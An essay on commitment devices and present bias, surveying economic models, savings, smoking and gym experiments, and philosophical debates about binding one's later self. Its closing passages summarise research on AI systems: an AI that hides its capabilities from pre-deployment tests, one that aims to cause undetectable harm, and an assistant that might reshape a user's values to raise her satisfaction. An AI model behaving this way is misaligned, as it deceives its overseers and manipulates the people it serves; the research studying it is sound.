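An earlier deadline would not help her. Heidhues and Strack prove that a person with present bias, whether naive or sophisticated, never wants an earlier deadline if each day's benefit or cost is an independent draw from the same distribution. The student with the report, by contrast, wanted a deadline because she knew the work would take more effort on Friday than on Thursday. A tax can therefore be useful when a deadline isn't. Someone who believes she will have no present bias would never accept this tax, so willingness to pay it is evidence that a person expects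 self-control problems.

### Buying commitment from someone who can't see the bias

The drawback of removing options and burning money is that they also affect the later self when it has good reasons for its choice. A bank that can both charge and reward its customers may be able to avoid this drawback. *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2013) considers a saver who will put aside an amount a, where a negative amount is a withdrawal. The present self values this at s · B(a) − a, where B(a) is the benefit at retirement and s depends on circumstances that only the later self will see. The later self gives the benefit only β times as much weight.

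If the bank pays 1 − β for every dollar saved and charges the same for every dollar withdrawn, the later self maximises

β · s · B(a) − a + (1 − β) · a = β · [s · B(a) − a],

which ranks all amounts exactly as the present self does. With β at 0.8, a reward of 20 cents per dollar is enough. The later self can respond fully to its circumstances, so the present self doesn't have to choose between commitment and flexibility. The bank can recover the cost of the rewards through a fee in advance, which a sophisticated saver is willing to pay.

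But the bank has to know β. If it can't tell which customers are biased, unbiased customers will also want the account with rewards, since they expect to save more and withdraw less. To keep them out, the bank has to offer them better terms on their own account, which reduces its profit. It can limit this loss by making the account with rewards less attractive to them.

Galperti shows that the best way for the bank to do this is to reduce flexibility at both ends. Suppose the right amounts in four possible circumstances are deposits of 2 and 1 and withdrawals of 1 and 2. The account for biased savers might reduce the rewards for large deposits and raise the charges for large withdrawals, so that they deposit 0.9 in both good circumstances and withdraw 0.5 in both bad ones. Biased savers therefore get less flexibility than they would if the bank could see their bias.

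The bank may also need to keep biased savers out of the account for unbiased savers, which it can do by adding tempting options to that account. An unbiased saver ignores these options, but a biased one foresees that they would tempt her and chooses the other account. A government that cares about savers' welfare could do better than a profit-seeking bank, but it might still have to restrict some savers too much.

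### One limit for agents with different biases

A principal who can't use payments may face the same uncertainty about the agent's bias. In the standard case, suppose the bias b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Raising the cap c slightly changes the expected loss at a rate equal to the average of b² − (1 − c)² over the two biases, so the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average b², or about 0.64. If the bias were known to be 0.3, the average of the two, the best cap would be 0.7. Uncertainty lowers the best cap because large biases do disproportionate harm.

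The principal could also let agents choose between different sets of permitted actions, hoping their choice will reveal their bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that this is not worthwhile if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, meaning roughly that she dislikes large errors much more than small ones. She should then set the same cap for everyone. In Laussel and Long's model, where voters don't know a politician's preferred policy, the constitution should include both a cap and a floor.

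Recent work applies these ideas to AI systems whose aims their designers can't verify. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which facts about patients an AI may use when it recommends a treatment. The AI may be trying to help, or to do as much harm as it can without contradicting the designer's existing data. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI can only separate 1% of all patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. Letting it single out a larger group increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The designer should therefore reveal every fact if confident in the AI and none if sufficiently worried. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) finds that testing an AI agent's capabilities before capping its actions can help if more capable agents are less biased, but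 not if they are more biased, because an agent can hide its capabilities.

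## What happens when people are offered commitment devices

In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice, T seconds before this one, in which the pigeons could either keep both options or remove the smaller reward. When T was short, the pigeons kept both options and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they removed it.

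Discounting that is steep at first and then more gradual predicts this reversal. If a reward t seconds away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), then at the time of the early decision the smaller reward is worth 2/(1 + T) and the larger one is worth 4/(5 + T), so the larger reward is worth more once T exceeds 3. A pigeon can behave this way without knowing anything about its own impatience, as long as it has learned what each alternative leads to.

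In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could commit early to being punished if they later took the smaller reward, which remained available. Pigeons that had committed still occasionally took the smaller reward and were punished.

People are also more likely to wait for a larger reward if they can rule out the earlier one. In the first study in *Restricting Temptations*, 58 people chose the larger reward more often when they could bind themselves in advance than when they had to rely on willpower. Those who gave in most often when relying on willpower gained the most from binding themselves. A second study with 20 people also found an advantage over willpower, but no significant advantage over a simple choice between the two rewards.

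### The effect of an offer and the effect on those who accept

Outside the laboratory, people can refuse a commitment device, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse, perhaps because they were already more determined to save or quit smoking. Researchers therefore offer the device to a random group and compare everyone in that group, including those who refuse, with people who received no offer. The difference in average outcomes is the effect of the offer. If the offer changes nothing for people who refuse, dividing this effect by the share who accept gives the device's average effect on those who accept.

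Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), also in the Philippines, offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) worked with 102 employees of a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, who earned a fixed amount for each field they entered. As Dean describes the experiment, workers could sometimes choose a daily target and receive only half their pay if they missed it. A target of zero left the ordinary contract in place. Choosing a positive target could lower a worker's pay for a given amount of work but never raise it, so someone sure of her future effort had no reason to choose one.

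The figures for savers and smokers in the next table come from *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018), which reports a new experiment and reviews earlier ones. The last column divides the effect of the offer by the share of people who accepted it.

| Experiment | Accepted | Kept to the contract | Effect of the offer | Effect per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked savings | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount | 411 pesos more saved in a year | About 1,470 pesos |
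| Smokers' deposits | 11% | 34% | 3 percentage points more quit | About 27 points |
| Data-entry targets | 28% of days | 97% | 120 more fields a day | About 430 fields |

The savings offer raised average savings by 81%, but half of the people who accepted it made no deposits after their first. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year. A large average effect can therefore come from a minority of those who accept.

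Among the smokers who accepted, 34% passed the test, but about 7% would have quit anyway. The 66% who failed lost an average of 277 pesos each. A smoker who wants to quit might well risk a loss of that size for a 27-percentage-point increase in her chance of success.

The data-entry workers chose a positive target on 36% of the days they came to work, or 28% of all days, and hardly ever missed it. On days with a target, output rose by an estimated 430 fields, about 8% of the average. Kaur and colleagues also found that some workers worked much harder as their weekly payday approached, which suggests that they were present-biased and had the most to gain from a target. Those workers were more likely to choose targets, increasingly so as they gained experience, and their output rose more. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people who accept commitment know why they need it.

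The offer raised output by 156 fields when workers chose their target the evening before and by 84 when they chose it in the morning. The larger evening effect fits the theory that people should commit before temptation arrives, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

In 2002, Ariely and Wertenbroch let students set their own deadlines for essays, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. According to John, 68% set themselves deadlines (Dean says 73%), and all of them submitted on time. Punctuality alone doesn't show that the deadlines helped, since students may choose dates they would have met anyway. When Ariely and Wertenbroch paid people to proofread three texts, with a fine of a dollar for each day late, participants were late by an average of eight days in total.

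Bisin and Hyndman (2018) compared people who could set themselves deadlines with people who could not. In their first study, everyone had one task, and 57% of those who could set a deadline finished on time, compared with 46% of the others. In the second, everyone had three tasks, and 37% of those who could set deadlines finished on time, compared with 47% of the others. The researchers did not accept late work, so anyone who missed a deadline lost the chance to finish later and collect $15 to $20. An early deadline can therefore reduce how much work people complete, even if they set the deadline themselves.

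### Do people prefer stronger restrictions?

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, asked people to divide money between a liquid account and a commitment account. They randomly assigned each person's commitment account a 10% penalty for early withdrawal, a 20% penalty, or a ban on early withdrawals. In the version they presented in 2012, both accounts paid 22% a year, and each participant chose the date when the commitment account would become liquid too.

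When the two accounts paid the same interest, stronger restrictions attracted more money. Dean lists take-up rates of 39–46% for the accounts with penalties and 56% for the one that allowed no withdrawals. As with Laibson's illiquid asset, only people who want protection from their later selves have a reason to use the commitment account, and a higher penalty protects them better. Beshears, Choi and colleagues prove in *Self Control and Commitment*, an earlier version of the work, that such savers can prefer the least liquid account even though they might need the money in an emergency.

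When the commitment account paid more interest than the liquid one, higher penalties no longer clearly increased the amount people put into it. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the extra interest attracted people who had no present bias or did not foresee their own. These people want the interest but not the penalty.

The participants were dividing money the researchers had given them, so we can't assume they would lock up their wages as readily. The experiment still counts against the idea that people accept commitment only when it is too weak to matter.

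### Buyers who pay the penalty

John's experiment covered 913 people, mostly women who managed the household budget, in low- and middle-income areas of two towns in the Philippines. A bank representative visited them, helped them plan their saving for a coming expense, such as school fees, and offered them an ordinary account with a free opening balance. The bank then offered half of them an account that bound them to weekly or fortnightly instalments, and offered a quarter an account like Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's. The rest received no further offer.

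Clients of the instalment account set their own penalty, above a minimum, and forfeited it to charity if they fell three instalments behind. By the date when each person needed the money, on average about four months later, the control group had saved only 27 pesos.

| | Instalments | Blocked withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27% | 42% |
| Effect of the offer on savings | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
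| Effect on those who accepted | 1,392 pesos | 303 pesos |
| Made no deposit after the first | 31% | 79% |

(John's estimates for those who accepted are slightly lower than division by these take-up rates would give, because they cover only people who had made a savings plan.)

The instalment account did much better, with an average gain of 1,392 pesos, as we would expect from Amador and colleagues' result that a minimum-savings rule is often best. Yet most clients lost money, because 63 of the 114 defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted had saved nothing beyond the opening deposit.

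Bad luck does not explain these defaults well. John estimated from a later survey that each household had a 2.8% chance of an emergency in any week. Even if every emergency had forced a default, only about three of the 114 clients would have dropped out in the first week, and about 37% would have dropped out over a typical 16-week plan. But 35 clients stopped right after the opening deposit, and only ten defaulted after making more than five further payments.

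About 80% of clients chose the minimum penalty allowed. John thinks that many clients underestimated their present bias and chose penalties too small to change their behavior, like the student who set her fine too low. John's model also explains why someone more aware of her present bias might refuse the contract.

Suppose a woman earns $100 in each of two months and wants something that costs $160 and is worth $165 to her. She has to save $60 in the first month, but each month there is a 20% chance that she will lose that month's income and be unable to buy it. Her true β is 0.5. Saving $60 is worth an average of $64 in the second month, which she discounts to $32 when the first month arrives. She will therefore save only if the penalty for not saving is at least $28. If she loses her income in the first month, she has to pay the penalty even though she had nothing to save.

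| β she believes she has | Penalty she thinks she needs | Expected cost of the penalty | Expected gain from saving | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $28 | $5.60 | $3.20 | She refuses and does not save |
| 0.75 | $12 | $2.40 | $3.20 | She accepts, does not save and pays $12 |
| 1 | None | – | – | She sees no need for the contract and does not save |

Only the woman who partly understands her bias buys the contract, and it harms her. A minimum penalty above $16 would protect her by making the contract look too expensive, but a minimum of $14 would raise her loss by $2.

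To test this explanation, John measured present bias from choices between earlier and later payments. To find out who was aware of their bias, she asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers and say how many they would ideally use in the first of two years, and how many they would be tempted to use. Present-biased people who reported more temptation were less likely to accept the instalment account, by about seven percentage points for each additional voucher. Among those who did accept, people who reported more temptation set higher penalties, by about 23 pesos per voucher.

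The pattern fits the model, but the evidence comes from few people. Only 17% of the sample showed present bias, so if the share was similar among buyers, the result about penalties depends on fewer than twenty present-biased buyers. A larger share, 19%, appeared more patient about the present than about the future, which suggests that the measure is noisy.

People may also want to protect their money from others, even if they don't expect to misspend it themselves. Those who faced strong financial demands from relatives, friends and neighbours were about 12 percentage points more likely to accept the account with blocked withdrawals, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

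John found low success rates in several other experiments. People who bet on their own weight loss staked an average of $143 and won only 20% of the time. Of those who paid in advance for preventive visits to a doctor, 34% attended even one. The data-entry workers were an exception, which John attributes to the large penalties the researchers set and the cautious targets the workers set.

### Why people who know themselves may still refuse

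Commitment devices of this kind are rare outside experiments. Laibson (2015) notes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that very few have appeared on the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. For example, two economists and a student they recruited founded stickK, a website where people stake money on their goals. In experiments, people who accept a free restriction often refuse to pay much for it.

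Laibson explains this with a model of a task that takes an hour. The cost of that hour varies independently from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between m − h and m + h. The person learns each day's cost only that morning, and every day of delay costs her L. Before the first day, she can set a binding deadline that forces her to do the task on that day, whatever the hour costs. Otherwise, her later selves decide when to do it.

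A sophisticated person gains from a free deadline only if

[h − (1 − β)m] / (2 − β) < L < [h + (1 − β)m] / β.

If L is below the lower limit, delay does her so little harm that she would rather be free to wait for a day when her time is less valuable. If L is above the upper limit, delay does her so much harm that she would do the task on the first day even without a deadline. If β is 1, both limits equal h, so no value of L lies between them.

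Laibson sets β at 0.7, m at $20 and L at $5 a day, which is roughly what a typical American household might lose by delaying enrolment in a pension plan with employer contributions. With these numbers, the deadline is worthwhile only if h is below 12.5. The next table shows the total expected cost of effort and delay. Its middle columns compare a person who foresees her bias correctly with one who believes her β is 0.85.

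| Cost of the hour | Expected cost with no deadline, if she foresees her bias | Expected cost with no deadline, if she believes β is 0.85 | Cost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 to $25 | $23.07 | $20.72 | $20 |
| $10 to $30 | $21.18 | $19.62 | $20 |
| $0 to $40 | $15.97 | $15.23 | $20 |

In the last row, uncertainty alone makes the deadline a bad choice. She procrastinates, but the delay also gives her a chance to find a day when the hour costs little. Without present bias, her expected cost would be $15, so the bias costs her less than a dollar, while the deadline would cost her about $4.

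The middle row shows the effect of partial naivety. The deadline would save her $1.18, but if she believes her β is 0.85, she expects to do better without it and refuses it. Overconfidence of this kind is common. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) cites a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions, of whom 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded.

Finally, setting up the deadline takes time or money. Laibson's rough estimate is $5, which is more than the deadline would save in any row of the table. At that price, and with β at 0.7, even a sophisticated person would refuse the deadline unless the cost of her hour was almost certain or varied by more than $159 in either direction. Laibson concludes that free or nearly free devices may still attract users, but that demand for commitment should be rare in tasks like this one. The result may not apply to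 tasks where procrastination does more harm, or where a device can allow for exceptions.

Low demand is therefore poor evidence that people have no present bias. But many experiments find more demand than this model predicts. Among the experiments in Dean's list that removed options, an average of 45% of people accepted the offer.

### Accepting contracts to do more and to do less

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between receiving $80 unconditionally and receiving $80 only if they visited at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16.

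The researchers then offered the opposite contracts, which paid $80 only if the member visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of members accepted each one. About half of the people who accepted contracts for more visits also accepted contracts for fewer, though few people can need help both going to the gym and staying away from it. Members who expected to exceed the limit comfortably were almost as likely to accept it as those who did not, so people were not simply accepting conditions they expected to meet anyway.

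Carrera and colleagues use a simple case to show why few members should have wanted these contracts. Suppose the cost of one visit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its later benefit is b. Write β̃ for the β that a member believes she has. Without commitment she expects to go only if the cost is below β̃b. A binding commitment helps her when the cost is between β̃b and b, and harms her when it is above b. The average gain and loss are

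(1 − β̃)²b²/2 and (1 − b)²/2,

so she should commit herself only if (1 − β̃)b is greater than 1 − b. (The 2020 version of the paper prints this condition the wrong way round.) Carrera and colleagues estimate that β̃ averaged 0.84. At that value, commitment is worthwhile only if a visit has less than a 14% chance of costing more than it is worth. Illness, work and bad weather can easily make the chance higher.

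Their explanation for the high take-up is that people evaluate unfamiliar contracts with some error, and may also feel pressure to accept an offer. Errors in a yes-or-no choice do not cancel out when few people truly want to say yes. If 5% want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, the share who accept is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Nearly three times as many people accept the contract as want it, and about two-thirds of those who accept do so by mistake.

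Such errors can also explain why the same people accept opposite contracts. Suppose 60% of members understand both contracts and reject them, while the other 40% decide on each by tossing a coin. Only 20% of all members will accept a given contract, but half of those who accept one will also accept the other. People who like saying yes to offers would produce a similar pattern.

To test whether self-knowledge increases demand for commitment, the researchers told a random group of members how often they had visited in the past, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their present bias, lowering the average β̃ from 0.86 to 0.78, but also less likely to accept contracts for more visits. A member who expects to go less often sees a greater risk of missing the threshold and losing $80.

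The researchers also measured awareness of self-control problems in a way that was less sensitive to errors. Suppose a member expects to visit 8 times if the gym pays her $1 a visit, and 10 times if it pays $2. If she expected no self-control problem, the higher rate would be worth about $9 to her, or $1 more for each of about 9 visits. If she would give up $13 for it, the additional $4 is what she would pay to get her later self to go two more times. Individual answers may be too high or too low, but errors in amounts of money tend to cancel out over a large group. On average, members valued an additional visit by their later selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, so many of them foresaw a problem. Yet members who put a higher value on changing their behaviour were no more likely to accept the commitment contracts.

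### What the gym contracts were worth

Carrera and colleagues assigned some members at random to a contract that paid $80 for at least 12 visits, and it raised their attendance by 3.51 visits over the four weeks. Because assignment was random, this is the contract's effect on members in general, whether or not they wanted it.

Members who accepted contracts exercised more but were not necessarily better off. The researchers estimated a true average β of 0.55 and a later benefit of $9.66 for each visit, then calculated members' welfare without the extra weight on the present. By this standard, people who accepted the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits lost an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51, respectively.

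Many of them missed the threshold and lost the $80. The contracts also led to badly timed exercise, because the twelfth visit earned the whole $80 and earlier visits earned nothing immediately. A member could put off her visits in the first weeks and then have to go on very inconvenient days to avoid losing the money.

Someone else can use the lost payments, so they are not a loss to society as a whole. Carrera and colleagues count them as a transfer and find that the contracts produced a modest gain overall. A fixed payment for every visit, offered to all members and set to raise average attendance by the same amount, did much better. They estimate that the best payment would be $7.54 a visit. A fixed payment rewards every visit equally, and people can benefit from it without recognising their own bias.

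These estimates depend on the model of present bias and on this gym, and the researchers do not claim that commitment contracts fail everywhere. The data-entry workers could choose a new target each day and learn from the results, whereas the gym members decided only once about an unfamiliar four-week contract.

### Limits on phones and social media

Software that limits access to apps and websites gives people many chances to adopt a restriction and then abandon it. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) mentions a review of 367 such tools. About half of those for the Chrome browser hid distracting features such as Facebook's news feed, and about 60% of those on Google's app store blocked apps.

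Bryan and colleagues distinguish hard commitments, which carry real penalties for breaking them, from soft ones, whose consequences are mainly psychological. Digital tools range from soft to hard. Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss a limit with a tap, while the program Freedom can block a website in a way they cannot override. Lukoff and colleagues report that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more but can frustrate people so much that they stop using them. Users of another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones, though they kept hoping to go back.

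Blocking a whole app also removes uses that people value. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American users of YouTube, and about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to start within a month. About a third of their goals involved watching less, and around half involved watching different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. Blocking YouTube would be a poor way to change what they watch.

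The researchers therefore built an app with two modes, one that opened on YouTube's recommendations and one that opened on a search box. In a three-week trial, 46 people who wanted to change their habits spent a week with each mode alone and a week with a version that let them switch freely. The switchable version generally left them more satisfied and better able to pursue their goals than the recommendations alone, and gave them a greater sense of control.

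Someone who is easily tempted can leave the search mode at any moment, so the switch is a very soft commitment. It can still help because people can find the video they came for before any recommendations appear, and then decide whether to explore. The trial was too short to show whether they would keep starting with a search after several months.

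## Whose values decide whether the restriction was a gain

Every calculation so far has used the present self's utility, even where the later self chose by other values. This makes sense if we want to know whether the present self should restrict the menu, since that is the self making the decision. It is harder to justify if we want to know whether the restriction benefited the person, because the later self is bound by the restriction and may be worse off by its own values.

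### The young Russian and his wife

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

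Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Most people make an exception when something clouds a person's judgement, so a smoker who made you promise never to give him cigarettes can't release you by begging for one. But the middle-aged Russian may be thinking clearly. In that case, Parfit argues, his wife can believe she is still bound only if she made her promise, in some sense, to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

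This rests on Parfit's view that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken over decades. When they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit concludes that someone may rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow.

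Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning undermines the document. If a promise commits only the self that makes it, the young man cannot sign away land that his later self will inherit. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too. If she is also a new self, she never made the promise. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and it is unclear which is stronger.

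Parfit's own view also gives later selves some protection. He compares them to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves, and argues that it is wrong to treat one's future self in any way that it would be wrong to treat another person. His example is a boy who takes up smoking, but the principle would also limit how tightly a person may bind a later self.

The example makes it plausible that a wife can owe loyalty to her husband's earlier values after he has sincerely changed his mind, but it doesn't settle whether those values should take priority. Many readers will approve of giving land to peasants, which may explain why they side with the young man. Suppose he had instead feared becoming generous and signed a document to stop himself from ever giving the land away. The commitment would have the same structure, but few people would want his wife to hold him to it.

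### Four standards of benefit

One possible standard gives authority to the present self's values because the present self is the one deciding. But each later self will also be the present self when it decides. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) raises this problem for resolute choice, a theory on which an agent picks the plan it now likes best and keeps to it. Anyone offered a choice of plans for her whole life would have to follow the one she picked until she died, and Pettigrew sees no clear reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

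Another standard is a person's long-run preference, with present bias counted as an error. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who at 1 pm wants to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on than stay for thirty. Once he has logged on, he wants the thirty minutes. By 1:31 he has logged off and ranks the options as he did at the start. An app that cuts him off after five minutes serves the values he holds before and after the session. Carrera and colleagues used this kind of standard when they measured gym members' welfare without the extra weight that present bias gives to the present.

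The long-run standard does not settle whose values count when the change in values lasts. Someone who adopts a child may come to value time with the child above time with friends, and never change back. She could ask which set of values she would prefer to have, but Pettigrew points out that this preference often changes along with the values themselves.

In an earlier book, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a third standard, on which every self counts. A person should choose the option with the highest weighted average

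α₁ · U₁ + α₂ · U₂ + α₃ · U₃ + …,

where each U is the utility that one past, present or future self assigns to the option, and the weights α add up to 1. One of his characters, Aneri, can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She would value conservation work at 6 throughout her life. Her past and present selves value police work at 2, but if she joins the police, she will come to share her colleagues' values and rate it at 18. With a weight of w on her future self, police work is worth 2 + 16w, so she should join if w is above 1/4.

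If her three selves had equal weight, she would join. But by the same arithmetic, someone in an oppressive society should sometimes learn to approve of the oppression instead of reducing it. Pettigrew calls this conclusion monstrous in some cases, so he proposes giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to those of the current self.

Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando wants to accept, but the choice is binding and he expects to prefer, once retired, to leave the money to his children. Suppose he now values accepting at 10 and declining at 6, while his retired self will value them at 4 and 12. He should accept if the retired self's weight is below 1/3. If the retired self instead valued declining at 24, the limit would be 1/6. Pettigrew argues that Fernando would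 still accept, because a self with more extreme values is further from his own and so gets less weight. This works only if the weight falls fast enough, because when the retired self's potential gain is very large, even a small weight on it can make declining the better choice.

The weighted average does not remove the conflict between selves either. If each self gives its own values a weight of 3/4 and the other's 1/4, Fernando scores accepting at 8.5 and declining at 7.5. The retired Fernando would score them at 5.5 and 10.5, so he would cancel the donation if he could.

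The most cautious standard is unanimity, which counts a restriction as a gain only if it is a gain by the values of every self. This standard doesn't require weighting the selves against each other, but under it neither Fernando's donation nor the Russian's document counts as a gain.

### The saving example under each standard

In the saving example from the opening section, suppose the later self spends in normal times with probability 0.75. Removing the option to spend then gains 0.6 · 6 − 3 = 0.6, judged by the present self's values.

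Now suppose that the self that wants to spend in normal times would gain 3 by its own values, and that all selves agree about emergencies. If that self has a weight of w, the net gain from removal is

0.6 · [6(1 − w) − 3w] − 3 = 0.6 − 5.4w,

which is positive only if w is below 1/9. The next table sets w at 0.2.

| Why the later self spends | Present self's values | Long-run preference | Weighted average | Unanimity |
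|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misjudges the situation | Remove (0.6) | Remove (0.6) | Remove (0.6) | Remove |
| It is briefly tempted | Remove (0.6) | Remove (0.6) | Keep (−0.48) | Keep |
| Its values have drifted for good | Remove (0.6) | No verdict | Keep (−0.48) | Keep |

A later self that misjudges the situation has the same values as the present self, so all four standards agree. With temptation, the result depends largely on whether a craving that lasts an hour counts as a self. If we give it a weight of 0.05, the weighted average favours removal by 0.33. If we give it no weight, unanimity favours removal as well.

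The weighted average also requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. The later self's preference for spending doesn't determine whether its gain should count as 3 or 6, and counting it as 6 lowers the limit on w from 1/9 to 1/12.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses as a model of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his 2000 book on the subject, lists passion, changes in preferences and time-inconsistency as reasons why people restrict themselves. They may remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it or keep themselves from finding out that it exists.

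In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains that he has changed his mind about constitutions, which he had thought of as commitment devices by which a society binds itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that even Odysseus restricted others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

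The conservative government that borrowed to restrain its successor was clearly binding somebody else. Seip's remark was about politics, but it is also relevant to individuals if we think of a later self with different values as another person. Fernando's donation would come out of the retired man's income, and the young Russian is giving away an estate he doesn't yet own.

### When the later self may be wiser

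A later self usually has more experience and better information. If someone expects her later self to judge at least as well as she does now, she seems to have little reason to overrule it.

One reply is that people often change their values without reflecting on them. Suppose a donor moves to a city where none of her new friends give to charity. Giving no longer brings her the company and respect it used to, so she gradually stops, and then finds arguments to justify stopping. Her change in values is poor evidence that her old values were mistaken.

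But her old values may have come from her circumstances too, perhaps from the friends she had at twenty. To bind herself, she needs to trust her present judgement as well as distrust her later judgement. If she is more confident that she should help others than that she has found the best way to do it, a donor-advised fund would suit her, because it leaves the choice of charity open.

The later self's approval may not settle whether a restriction was a gain, because the restriction could have gradually changed the values behind that approval. Pettigrew discusses Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection to using such approval as a test. In his version, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. His approval doesn't justify the pressure, because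 the pressure led to the values by which he now approves.

### Telling drift from learning in advance

The test in the opening section for telling drift from learning was what the present self would choose if it knew everything the later self will know. The present self can't apply this test in advance, but it can write down which discoveries would change its mind and arrange for the restriction to lapse if one of them occurs. For example, a donor might commit her money to a malaria charity on terms that release her if an independent evaluator finds a more effective charity, but not if she merely loses interest in malaria.

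She can't foresee every discovery, so she may also need someone who shares her present values to judge new reasons. The Russian's wife could do this. Her husband asked her to refuse whatever he said, but he could have asked her to refuse unless his reasons would have convinced him as a young man. If he told her that a speculator was about to cheat the peasants out of the land, she should agree to revoke the document. If he had merely grown fond of the estate, she should refuse.

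Such a judge doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose that leaving a drifted self free loses 6, binding a self that has only learned loses 2, and the chance of drift is 1/4. Always binding the later self and always leaving it free then both lose 1.5 on average, compared with a judge who is never wrong. If the wife has a one-in-five chance of error in either case, her average loss is 0.2 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.6. With these numbers, she improves on both alternatives as long as she is right more than half the time. Beck's point about the wife matters here too, because if her own values drift, she may no longer judge by the young man's standards.

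### Psychiatric self-binding directives

In a psychiatric self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person with severe mental illness asks, while she is well, to be treated during a later episode even if she refuses treatment then. Her earlier request is meant to override that refusal once she is no longer legally competent to decide. Such a directive might help someone with schizophrenia who tends to stop taking medication when she feels she has recovered.

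The case for these directives is strongest when the illness clearly distorts the patient's judgement. Parfit's exception for clouded judgement then applies, and nobody has to claim that the ill patient is a different self. If she recovers and is glad of the treatment, her values before and after the episode agree, so the long-run standard supports the directive. The directive also gives her doctors her own view of what should happen, so they don't have to rely on theirs.

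The main argument against these directives is that the patient who refuses is the one who undergoes the treatment. Pettigrew notes that many theorists think people lose autonomy when someone removes an option they would have taken. The directive reduces autonomy if autonomy belongs to the self at a particular time, but it may be an exercise of autonomy if autonomy belongs to the person over her whole life. A refusal may also be a reasonable response to new information rather than a result of illness, as when a patient stops taking a drug because of side effects she didn't know about when she signed.

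Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, Circe had warned him what the Sirens' song would do, but doctors have to decide in each case whether illness explains a patient's refusal of treatment. If they wait until she is plainly incompetent, she may become very ill first, but if they act at the first signs of a relapse, they are more likely to overrule a sound decision. She can help by describing, while she is well, how her episodes usually begin.

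### AI systems that serve changing people

An AI assistant can be in the same position as the Russian's wife. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Unlike the wife, the assistant may have been trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction. It might then do best by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds eating badly.

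Carroll and colleagues model the person's values as a reward function that can change, partly in response to what the AI does. They compare eight objectives that designers could give the AI.

| Objective | What counts as a benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | What the person values at each moment, by her values at that moment | The AI may make her easier to please |
| Final reward | What she approves of at the end, looking back | The AI may influence her freely along the way |
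| Initial reward | What she valued at the start | The AI may lock in her old values |
| Natural shifts reward | What she would have valued at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve her values beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
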